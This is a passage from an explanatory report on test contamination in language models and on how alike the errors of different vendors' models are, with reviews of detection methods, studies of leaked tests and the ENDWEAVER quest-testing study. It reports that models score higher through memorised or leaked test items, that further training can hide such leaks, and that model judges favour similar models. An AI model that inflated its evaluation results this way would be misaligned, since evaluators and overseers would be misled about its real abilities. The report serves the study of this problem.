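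The ranking also depends on the method. Marking leaked items wrong moves Baidu's model from first place to last and Xiaomi's from second to third, but under the gentler estimate Baidu's model stays first at about 84. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is right that the top score cannot be accepted as reported, but its figures do not establish that Baidu's model is the weakest of the four.

### Hidden rules in the instructions

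The same researchers looked for leaks in post-trained models, where the usual sign is an agent that does well only on the familiar form of a task. They repeated a comparison by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, who had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, sometimes only by requiring lowercase file names. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8 per cent of the original tasks and 62.5 per cent of the changed ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. The similar drops could mean that the two models had similar exposure to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

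A second experiment produced more specific evidence. Terminal-Bench is a collection of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer, followed by hidden tests. In one task, the agent must write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, but the instructions omit the range allowed for each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included ranges for all four voices that matched those in the hidden test. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges, so this example alone could reflect general knowledge of music, but Kimi presented the ranges as instructions it had received.

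An automatic judge looked for such cases across the collection. When solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a rule found only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. When the researchers began the models' reasoning for them with a request to list the instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 for Kimi K3. General knowledge could explain some of these cases, but it does not easily explain why the newer model had so many more.

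The experiment repeated earlier work by R40 Research, which reported the strongest sign of a leaked test. When R40's researchers edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the rule. A model that had worked out the rule from the task should have changed its behaviour when the task changed.

### Half a text, and a colour code

Most commercial services do not offer a base model that will keep generating text after its answer. A simpler search works with any model that returns text. The evaluator supplies the first half of an item and checks whether the model writes the second half exactly. Ludwig and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and two kinds of public text that economists study.

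Ludwig and colleagues sampled 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and GPT-4o completed 344 of them exactly (3.4 per cent). It also completed 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 (0.6 per cent). These low rates are a poor guide to how many of the texts were in the training data. As Ludwig and colleagues point out, a model can benefit from having read a text without being able to recite it. The rates may also include texts the model never read, because official language is formulaic and a reader can sometimes guess the second half of a short bill title from the first.

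GPT-4o also predicted from the description alone whether a bill would pass. It was right for 91.2 per cent of bills in the House and 92.5 per cent in the Senate, which Ludwig and colleagues attribute to training on the bills. The completions are better evidence of such training, because so few bills pass that always predicting failure would have been right for 92.6 per cent of bills in the House and 94.0 per cent in the Senate.

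Some researchers try to solve the problem by telling the model to ignore what it knows. Ludwig and colleagues repeated their tests with an instruction to disregard anything after the date of the bill or headline. GPT-4o still completed 330 bills exactly, and the number of headlines it completed exactly rose from 60 to 73. The instruction did not remove the memorised text. GPT-4o may not have disobeyed, since a bill's description usually exists on the day the bill is introduced, and reciting it uses no later information. Either way, evaluators have no good reason to trust such an instruction.

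A model's reasoning can also show that it has seen a test before, even when nobody asks about it. The ARC puzzles, predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 games, show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask the solver to find the rule that turns one into the other. Language models receive the grids as numbers. When ARC's organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns these colours to these numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score.

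Knowing the colours does not help to solve a puzzle, and the organisers score models on unpublished puzzles, so this knowledge is a sign of task familiarity and does not show that any test item leaked. Familiarity matters because the unpublished puzzles resemble the public ones. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a vendor could exploit the resemblance by having a model generate new puzzles of the same kind, checking its solutions with a program, and training it on the successful ones, perhaps millions of them. A private puzzle is then unlikely to be very different from everything the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, by accident or design. Even a thorough search for leaked items would not detect it.

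### Detection methods and the access they need

These searches are one kind of contamination detection method. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on detection and sorts the methods by what each requires and assumes. The table groups the main methods by the access they need.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Access needed |
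|---|---|---|
| Direct search | Looks for the test items in the training text | Training data |
| Probability | Checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the items | Output probabilities |
| Relative probability | Compares that probability with the one for a reworded or reordered version, or with another model's | Output probabilities |
| Completion | Supplies part of an item, or only the test's name, and looks for the rest | Finished text |
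| Altered test | Changes the items and checks whether the score falls | Finished text |

Searching the training data directly is the only method that needs no assumption about how models remember, but it is almost never possible. Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024 and found that none had a disclosed training set.

Every other method depends on an assumption that can fail. A text may have a high probability because it is simple or conventional. A reworded version may have a lower probability because the replacement words are rarer. Completion misses any text that the model was trained on but cannot reproduce. A request that gives only the test's name will fail if the training text contained the questions without the name.

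Fu and colleagues tested three of these assumptions on models whose training data are public. For each model, they took up to 1,000 texts it had trained on and up to 1,000 from the same source that it had not, and measured how often a method rated a seen text as more likely to be training data than an unseen one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. For texts from pretraining, the average over all the methods was between 49 and 53 per cent, depending on the source. For texts from fine-tuning, results varied widely, and one method reached 99.4 per cent on one collection of medical texts.

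When the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, the same methods could look excellent or worse than guessing, because they mostly measured which source was easier to predict. An evaluator who compares an old public test with a newly written one can make this mistake, because the tests will differ in other ways besides whether the model has seen them.

These results show that a model can train on a text without these methods detecting it. Leaked tests may still be detectable, because the models had seen their pretraining texts only about once or twice, whereas a popular test may appear on the web in many copies. But in the planting experiments, a few copies, and in some cases a single one, could be enough to raise a score.

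A newer method judges a whole test at once, which is easier than judging single items. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, place another item from the same test in front of each item and measure how the model's predictions change. If the test is new to the model, the extra item usually helps, because it shows the style and format. If the model has memorised the test, the extra item adds little and may disturb its recall. With Δ(x) as the average log-probability of item x with the extra item minus the average without it, the score for a test of N items is:

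contamination score = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / N

On models with known training data, this score ranked a seen collection above an unseen one 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 90 per cent for three older methods. The seen and unseen collections were different kinds of text, so part of this success could come from the mistake Fu and colleagues describe. A second experiment makes that less likely. The researchers fine-tuned four models on collections that included unseen ones, and the scores rose above 90 per cent each time.

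Zawalski and colleagues, who treat a score of 80 per cent as a warning, then applied the method to more than 40 recent models. Most scored well below that level, and a few stood out on particular tests. A high score does not prove that the test was in the training data, because training on similar material also raises the score. This is an advantage for an evaluator who worries about task familiarity, which can come from either source.

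The method is hard to use with several vendors because it needs output probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, which most commercial services do not provide. Ordinary scores also differ from test to test, so Zawalski and colleagues advise comparing models on the same test and looking for outliers. This works when exposure is specific to one vendor, but if every vendor's model has partly memorised a test, none will stand out, and their similar scores may make the test look clean.

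### When later training hides the leak

Detection is harder still in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half the questions from six tests and then tried ten detection methods. At first, several methods could distinguish the questions a model had seen from those it hadn't. After further training, even on clean questions, most methods did worse, and some fell to about chance.

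Wang and colleagues found that leaked questions still inflated a Qwen model's score after further training, by about 7 points compared with a clean model that had not had that training and by 5 points compared with a clean model that had. Many detection methods rely on a difference in confidence between seen and unseen questions. The further training made the model about equally confident on both, which removed this sign of the leak but left much of the benefit.

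In another experiment, models that could already reason well were trained on the leaked questions last. Their scores rose by 3 to 12 points on average, but almost all the detection methods performed at about chance. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind.

Vendors routinely train their models further, which can produce the same effect without any intent to deceive. But a vendor would also have a financial motive to hide a leak. Ravaut and colleagues estimate that a few points on a popular test could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

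Finding a test's text in a model can therefore establish that the model has seen the test, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that the model has not. For example, a method might detect 40 per cent of contaminated models and never raise a false alarm. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has seen the test, a clean result from this method lowers that probability only to 37.5 per cent.

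Clean results for three vendors' models are stronger evidence than one clean result if the method's misses are independent. In that case, and if a common source has contaminated either all three models or none, the probability of contamination falls to about 18 per cent. But the misses may have a common cause. Every vendor may have collected the same paraphrase of the test, which a search for exact wording cannot find. The second and third clean results would then add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 37.5 per cent.

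## How alike the mistakes of different vendors' models are

Models from three vendors provide three independent checks only if their errors tend to be independent. Researchers usually test this by comparing the models' mistakes, because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right. A question usually has several wrong answers, so two unrelated models should not keep choosing the same one.

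### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same option.

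On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match one time in three. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the models chose the same wrong option 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for random choices.

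Sharing a vendor made little difference. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions, but the researchers could not measure this effect on Helm.

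Accuracy mattered more, at least on Helm. When two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimates imply that they would do so about 74 per cent of the time. An evaluator who chooses the best model from each of several vendors is therefore likely to choose models whose mistakes are unusually alike.

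Models from different companies can make almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 of the Helm questions, about 22 per cent of the total, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of these. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

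similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose every question has four options and two models each give the right one a probability of 0.9 on average. Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.81. If observed agreement is 0.9, the models' similarity is 0.46. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

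Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. The bias extends to similar models from other vendors, so choosing a judge from a different company does not reliably remove it.

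Both studies' baselines assume that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option gets 70 per cent of the wrong answers and the other two get 20 and 10 per cent, independent models will agree on 54 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, instead of 33 per cent. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy. Two models that knew every answer would be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong, and their "wrong" answers would always match. Most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued in current models.

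### How many independent models a panel is worth

Several studies report the average error correlation, r, between k models. The earlier formula, n = k / (1 + (k − 1) r), converts this to the effective number of models, n. Other studies report n directly.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different vendors (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones.

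That correlation overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. Suppose 30 per cent of events happen, and two forecasters who know only this give probabilities that vary independently around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their errors will correlate at 0.95. The same problem affects a third set of data from Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65, but an unusual human rating would also shift every model's error in the same direction.

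Kohli had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and repeated the test on two related collections. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three collections. The 32 models counted as 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, no more than Kohli's nine, which counted as 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48.

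Three other studies cover different tasks:

- Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had models from seven vendors check claims about products against shop descriptions. Each model used three differently worded prompts, making 21 judges.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates of the kind physicists call Fermi estimates.

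The table applies the formula to all seven sets of results. The last column gives the limit for very large panels, 1/r.

| Study | Task | Models or judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Résumé ratings | 20 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
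| *Hidden Clones* | Questions about images | 17 | over 0.53 | under 1.8 | under 1.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Relations between sentences | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 2.0 to 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Product claims | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

(The correlations for Li and colleagues follow from their effective numbers. The 30 in the third row is a hypothetical panel, since that study's main results cover 15 models.)

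The effective number depends on what counts as an error. If 60 per cent of people give one answer to a question, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent a third, a right-or-wrong score treats the second and third answers as the same mistake. Li and colleagues also compared the models with the full spread of human answers. The 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 people when measured by how closely the panel's mix of answers matched the human mix, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 people when measured by how varied the models' departures from the human mix were.

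Some published correlations are between the marks that judges gave, not between their errors. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 between the marks that downloadable models gave to other models' answers on three collections. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because judges that marked every answer correctly would have a correlation of 1 despite making no errors.

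### What a different vendor adds

Models from different vendors usually make less similar mistakes than models from the same vendor. In the product study, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same vendor and 0.34 between judges from different vendors. By the formula, three prompts for one vendor's model count as 1.5 independent judges, and three vendors' models count as 1.8. *Hidden Clones* found error correlations of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families.

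The extra variety also made the product panel more accurate. Three vendors' models with one prompt each were right on 91.8 per cent of claims on average, compared with 89.9 per cent for one vendor's model with three prompts. A majority vote of all 21 judges was right on 95.2 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for the best single judge.

Part of the panel's 3.1-point lead may come from the way Scarinci and colleagues made the answer key. The program that wrote the product descriptions also labelled each claim. The researchers accepted a label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9 per cent of the claims. A single judge that correctly disagreed with both the majority and the label was therefore marked wrong. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels rejected 3 per cent. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since a single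 judge also gains whenever it makes the same mistake as the majority.

Kohli's panel did not do clearly better than its best member on any of the three collections. The panel scored 72.0 per cent against the best member's 71.8 on the first, 77.7 against 84.2 on the second and 88.7 against 91.2 on the third. Its members often made the same kind of mistake. On 51 of the 1,000 questions in the first collection, all nine models were wrong, and about half of those wrong answers were "contradiction".

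Kohli also found a much smaller difference, with correlations averaging only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same vendor than for pairs from different vendors, though the panel had just two same-vendor pairs. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different vendors and had a correlation of 0.60. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

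How differently two models write may be a better guide to how alike their mistakes are than which vendors made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including some as recent as GPT-5.6. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a standard text-compression program. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the answers share many patterns. They then tested the models on ten other question sets and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, correcting for chance and for how tempting each question's wrong answers were.

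The corrected score fell by about half, from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns to 0.086 for those with the most different ones. Even the most different pairs shared more failures than expected by chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing by themselves.

Choosing models for variety doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they tried, some replacement made the panel more varied and also raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th individually, and those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. They chose the replacements using the same questions on which they measured the gain, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

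### Hard questions or a common origin

Models can make correlated errors without sharing any training data if some questions are harder for all models, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that no model misses them, and each model independently misses 60 per cent of the rest. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.43, about what Kohli and Li and colleagues measured.

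Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both studies.) They borrowed a standard model from educational testing:

P(model j is right on item i) = σ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option was a separate item, so the formula could also account for tempting wrong options. Any correlation that remains after fitting is similarity between models that ability and difficulty do not explain.

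When every item had the same d, the remaining correlations were strongly positive, as in the earlier studies. When d could vary, they were much smaller, and some became slightly negative. By this measure, most of the apparent similarity came from differences in item difficulty.

But the formula can also hide real similarity, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their training data and design. The models appeared unrelated, because the formula treated any question they all missed as hard. When the researchers added other vendors' models, some of which got those questions right, the OpenAI models looked alike again. If all vendors' models share a blind spot, the formula can miss it because there are no other models to compare them with.

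To test whether models make similar mistakes because some questions are ambiguous, Kohli sorted the questions into three bands by how much the 100 people disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors among the questions in the same band. This kept any link between errors and human disagreement but removed every other link between the models' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so questions that people find ambiguous explain little of the similarity between models' errors. However, three bands are a coarse measure, and questions in the same band can still differ in difficulty.

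Kohli's comparison with human panels supports the same conclusion. Kohli simulated ten people by drawing answers at random from the real human answers to each question. The ten counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which corresponds to correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. Because the draws were independent for each question, these correlations measure the effect of ambiguity alone.

Question difficulty explains most of the similarity between models' mistakes when researchers estimate difficulty from how well models do, but little of it when they estimate it from how well people do, though the studies used different questions. Many of the shared errors may be on questions that are harder for language models than for people. Those questions could be harder because the models learned from the same texts, or because models of this type handle some problems badly regardless of their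 training data.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) presents its results as evidence against question difficulty as the explanation for models' similar mistakes. It scored how far models' answers deviated from what was wanted on 62 tasks. Within one group of models, the scores had an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after correcting for each question's average deviation. But a question can be unusually hard for that group, and correcting for an average may not remove this effect.

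Jo and colleagues found signs of a common origin on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where many small developers build on one another's models. The models there formed two groups, which matched developers and model families better than strengths in different subjects. On Helm, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike in the same way.

### Where likeness between vendors could come from

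The most obvious source of shared mistakes is the public web, because every vendor's crawler will collect a misconception that is widespread online. Spiro offers weak evidence that models learned some of their biases from people. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the models' forecasts tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as human forecasts. The correlation was 0.87, but it covers only five topics and is not statistically significant. It could also come from surprising outcomes, which would affect people's and models' errors on a topic in the same way.

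Similar post-training could also make models' mistakes alike, since vendors reward similar kinds of helpful answers and train them on similar tasks. Acharya and colleagues found their highest correlation, 0.71, on a collection whose reference marks came from GPT-4. They suggest that judges trained on similar marking schemes came to give similar marks, but they did not test this. Kohli found that asking the models to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. The models may share habits of reasoning, but this result doesn't show whether they learned them in pretraining or post-training.

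Some models may also learn directly from other vendors' models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, such as its answers or written reasoning. An Axios report from January 2025, cited in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), said that OpenAI believed the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have used output from OpenAI's models "inappropriately". *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) cites a Reuters report from February 2026 on an OpenAI memo that accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. It also cites an NBC News report in which Google said that attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini. These are companies' claims about rivals or attackers, and they do not show how much any released model learned in this way.

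Distillation can make a model measurably similar to another vendor's model. In *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some copies of a small Llama model from Meta on the written reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and others only on reference answers. They identified all the distilled copies by measuring how well each copy predicted Qwen's reasoning, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. They did not test whether the distilled copies also made Qwen's mistakes.

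Distillation could spread contamination by passing knowledge of a test from one vendor's model to another's. If the first model has memorised a page of quest solutions and writes them into its answers, a second model trained on those answers can learn the solutions even if its vendor never crawled the page.

Studies of shared errors can separate some of the possible causes. The study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5 per cent of its items as possible errors in the answer key, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5 per cent, so faulty answers in the key were not the main reason for the correlation there. But the studies cannot separate the effects of web text, post-training and distillation, since each can lead finished models to the same wrong answer. Researchers could distinguish these causes by comparing error correlations before and after post-training,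 or by training models on deliberately overlapping and separate texts.

### Shared mistakes and shared exposure

None of these studies measures whether the same test was in several vendors' training data. A low error correlation can't rule that out, because leaked questions that every model answers correctly add no shared errors.

Spiro marked 154 of the 568 forecasting questions, over a quarter, as probably leaked because all three models were extremely confident and correct. Removing these questions changed the average correlation between the models' errors only from 0.77 to 0.78, so the correlation did not reveal the possible leak. But GPT-4o's forecasts looked considerably worse without these questions, because its average squared error rose from 0.183 to 0.242. Some of the questions may simply have been easy, since the error of the human forecasts also rose, from 0.084 to 0.100.

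A high correlation between models' mistakes is only indirect evidence that the models were trained on the same material. If the shared mistakes come from learning from the same web pages, the models' training data probably also included the same game guides and public tests. But models can also make the same mistakes because the questions are hard, and a correlation with that cause is not evidence of shared training data. Until evaluators know how much each cause contributes, they cannot convert a correlation of 0.4 or 0.7 into a probability that every model has seen a test. The correlations still make it unsafe to assume that models from different vendors are independent.

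A mistake is better evidence of exposure when it can be traced to a particular source. In BugCraft, GPT-4o produced commands from older versions of Minecraft. If models from three vendors all produced the same outdated command, they would most likely all have learned it from old Minecraft pages, because bad reasoning alone is unlikely to produce outdated syntax.

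## How published studies use several vendors, and stronger designs

Cai and colleagues, who built the quest tester mentioned earlier, acknowledge that pretraining data may overlap with their quests. They respond in one sentence, saying that they use models from several vendors. Their results are detailed enough to check how much this helped.

### A quest tester in four games

The tool, ENDWEAVER, does smoke testing, which quickly checks that players can finish newly built content. Each quest has an easy, a medium and a hard ending, and a good test reaches all three. A language model lists different ways to finish the quest, breaks each into small tasks such as chopping a tomato, and writes code that turns the tasks into game inputs. ENDWEAVER runs these input sequences and records every game state they reach in a graph. It then merges identical states, removes detours and picks ten sequences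 that complete the quest.

Cai and colleagues tested ENDWEAVER on 32 quests in four games: nine in Mini RPG (a small role-playing game from earlier research), seven in Overcooked Plus (a harder, open-source version of a commercial cooking game), eleven in Minecraft and five combat tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the main comparison, it ran only on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of runs that completed a quest.

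| Method | Language model | Mini RPG | Overcooked Plus | Minecraft | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | 25.3 | 49.2 | 32.1 | 38.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | none | 54.4 | 68.5 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
| PPO | none | 62.5 | 56.2 | 43.7 | 64.6 |
| ELLM-PPO | GPT-4o | 74.6 | 78.4 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| ENDWEAVER | GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.2 |

The genetic algorithm combines and mutates action sequences and keeps the best. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns from rewards by trial and error. ELLM-PPO adds goals suggested by GPT-4o during part of the training.

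ENDWEAVER also took only 1,413 game steps in total in Minecraft, compared with 335,163 for PPO. But the random, genetic and PPO methods start with no knowledge of any game and have to discover by trial what each item requires, information that probably appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data. A model from any other vendor would give ENDWEAVER much the same advantage, so repeating this comparison with more vendors could not remove it.

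ELLM-PPO differs from PPO only in using goals from GPT-4o, which added 25 points in Minecraft and 12 in Mini RPG. Prior knowledge could explain the larger gain in Minecraft, since people have written far more about it than about Mini RPG, but PPO also left more room for improvement there.

Mini RPG provides the best evidence that ENDWEAVER can work without knowledge of a particular game. GPT-4o's training data is unlikely to include much about Mini RPG, yet ENDWEAVER completed every quest. The tool also gives the model information from the game's developers, such as the rules and level design, which reduces the need for prior knowledge of the game. But Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their quests rely on basic logic and common sense, which pretraining covers well, and that this contributes to the tool's stable performance. Any vendor's model would benefit from pretraining in the same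 way.

### Five models in one kitchen

Cai and colleagues then ran ENDWEAVER in Overcooked Plus with five models from four vendors. All five completed every quest. The table shows the percentage of successful runs that reached the hardest ending, and the percentage of runs that completed a quest after the researchers removed the graph.

| Model | Vendor | Hardest ending, full tool | Completion without the graph |
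|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 30.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 32.9 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 27.2 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 0 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 0 | 27.5 |

ENDWEAVER's 100 per cent completion rate is less impressive than it looks, because ENDWEAVER picks its output from sequences that have already completed the quest, so a model needs only a few workable plans. The graph makes this selection possible, and without the graph no model completed even half of its runs.

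The models differ more on the hardest ending, but not by vendor. GPT-4o reached it, while GPT-4o mini, from the same company, never did. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to reasoning ability. That is plausible, but the planting experiments found that larger models also memorize more of their training text, and the two models that failed are among their vendors' smaller ones. Comparing different models therefore cannot separate the effect of better reasoning from that of better memory.

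The five-model test shows that ENDWEAVER's success in this game does not depend on text that only OpenAI's models were trained on, because Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models did about as well. The graph helped every model, since removing it lowered completion by 54 to 94 points. Without the step in which the model lists different ways to finish a quest, all five models reached only the easiest ending. These removal tests are better evidence for the tool's design than the comparison with PPO, because they keep the model, and therefore its knowledge, the same. They don't rule out memory completely, since the listing step may work partly by prompting a model to recall a guide to the game.

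The results for models from several vendors cover only seven of the 32 quests. Cai and colleagues report no such results for Minecraft, where prior knowledge is most likely. Even if every model had done well there, that would only have ruled out an advantage that only OpenAI's models had.

### What other studies do

*LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Cai and colleagues and uses only OpenAI's models. It tests a method for working out which inputs make a program behave correctly, and treats using one vendor as a limit on how far the results apply to other models. To guard against leakage, the researchers wrote the test programs from scratch and kept them in private repositories. This is a better defence against item leakage than adding vendors, because no vendor could have collected the programs beforehand. The programs still perform familiar jobs such as sorting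 and searching, so task familiarity remains.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) combines several vendors with other precautions against leakage. It uses models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba to write artificial bugs, which programmers use to check how good their tests are. The researchers kept the test projects out of both the fine-tuning data and the examples that their tool could look up. Their checks suggested that leakage had little influence. But these precautions apply only to data that the researchers added themselves, and they acknowledge that the vendors may have used the test material in pretraining.

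Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, used five open-weight models to classify 625 software requirements from a public collection. They checked for leakage with the half-text test described earlier, but scored how similar each continuation was to the real second half instead of counting exact matches. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. The five models' averages were between 0.105 and 0.165, which Motger and colleagues did not consider strong evidence of memorisation.

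However, an average can obscure the fact that a model has memorised some of the requirements. If a model reproduced 5 per cent of them exactly (similarity 1) and scored 0.10 on the rest, its average would be 0.145. That is within the reported range, yet the model would have memorised about 31 requirements. Reporting the number of exact or nearly exact matches would have been more informative and required no extra work.

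*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 177 papers that used language models and appeared at a leading software-engineering conference from 2023 to 2025. Only 58 discussed contamination as a threat, though the share rose from 19 per cent in 2023 to 42 per cent in 2025. Three papers studied the problem specifically. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) found that researchers often use a language model for part of a study without reporting any threat to validity from the model.

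The problem is also common in computer security. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) identified data leakage in 57 per cent of the papers it reviewed. In one of its experiments, training a small code model on a fifth of the test set for a vulnerability-detection task raised the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11.

### What the guidelines ask for

Williams and colleagues recommend combining several measures: using data created after the model's training data, designing tests so that memorised answers don't help, removing duplicates, testing on several datasets, and removing parts of a method to see which ones matter. They do not list using models from several vendors.

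The most detailed guidelines are in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025, last revised June 2026), by Baltes, Angermeir and 20 colleagues. They ask researchers to report the exact model version and settings, include an open model as a baseline, and describe a study's limitations and how they addressed them. An open model makes a study easier to repeat, but Baltes and colleagues note that its training data often remain undisclosed. It may therefore be no easier to check for contamination than a closed model.

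Following these guidelines would make a study like Cai and colleagues' easier to repeat and judge. To estimate how much prior knowledge contributed, researchers also need to choose tasks and models for that purpose.

### Separate results for each vendor

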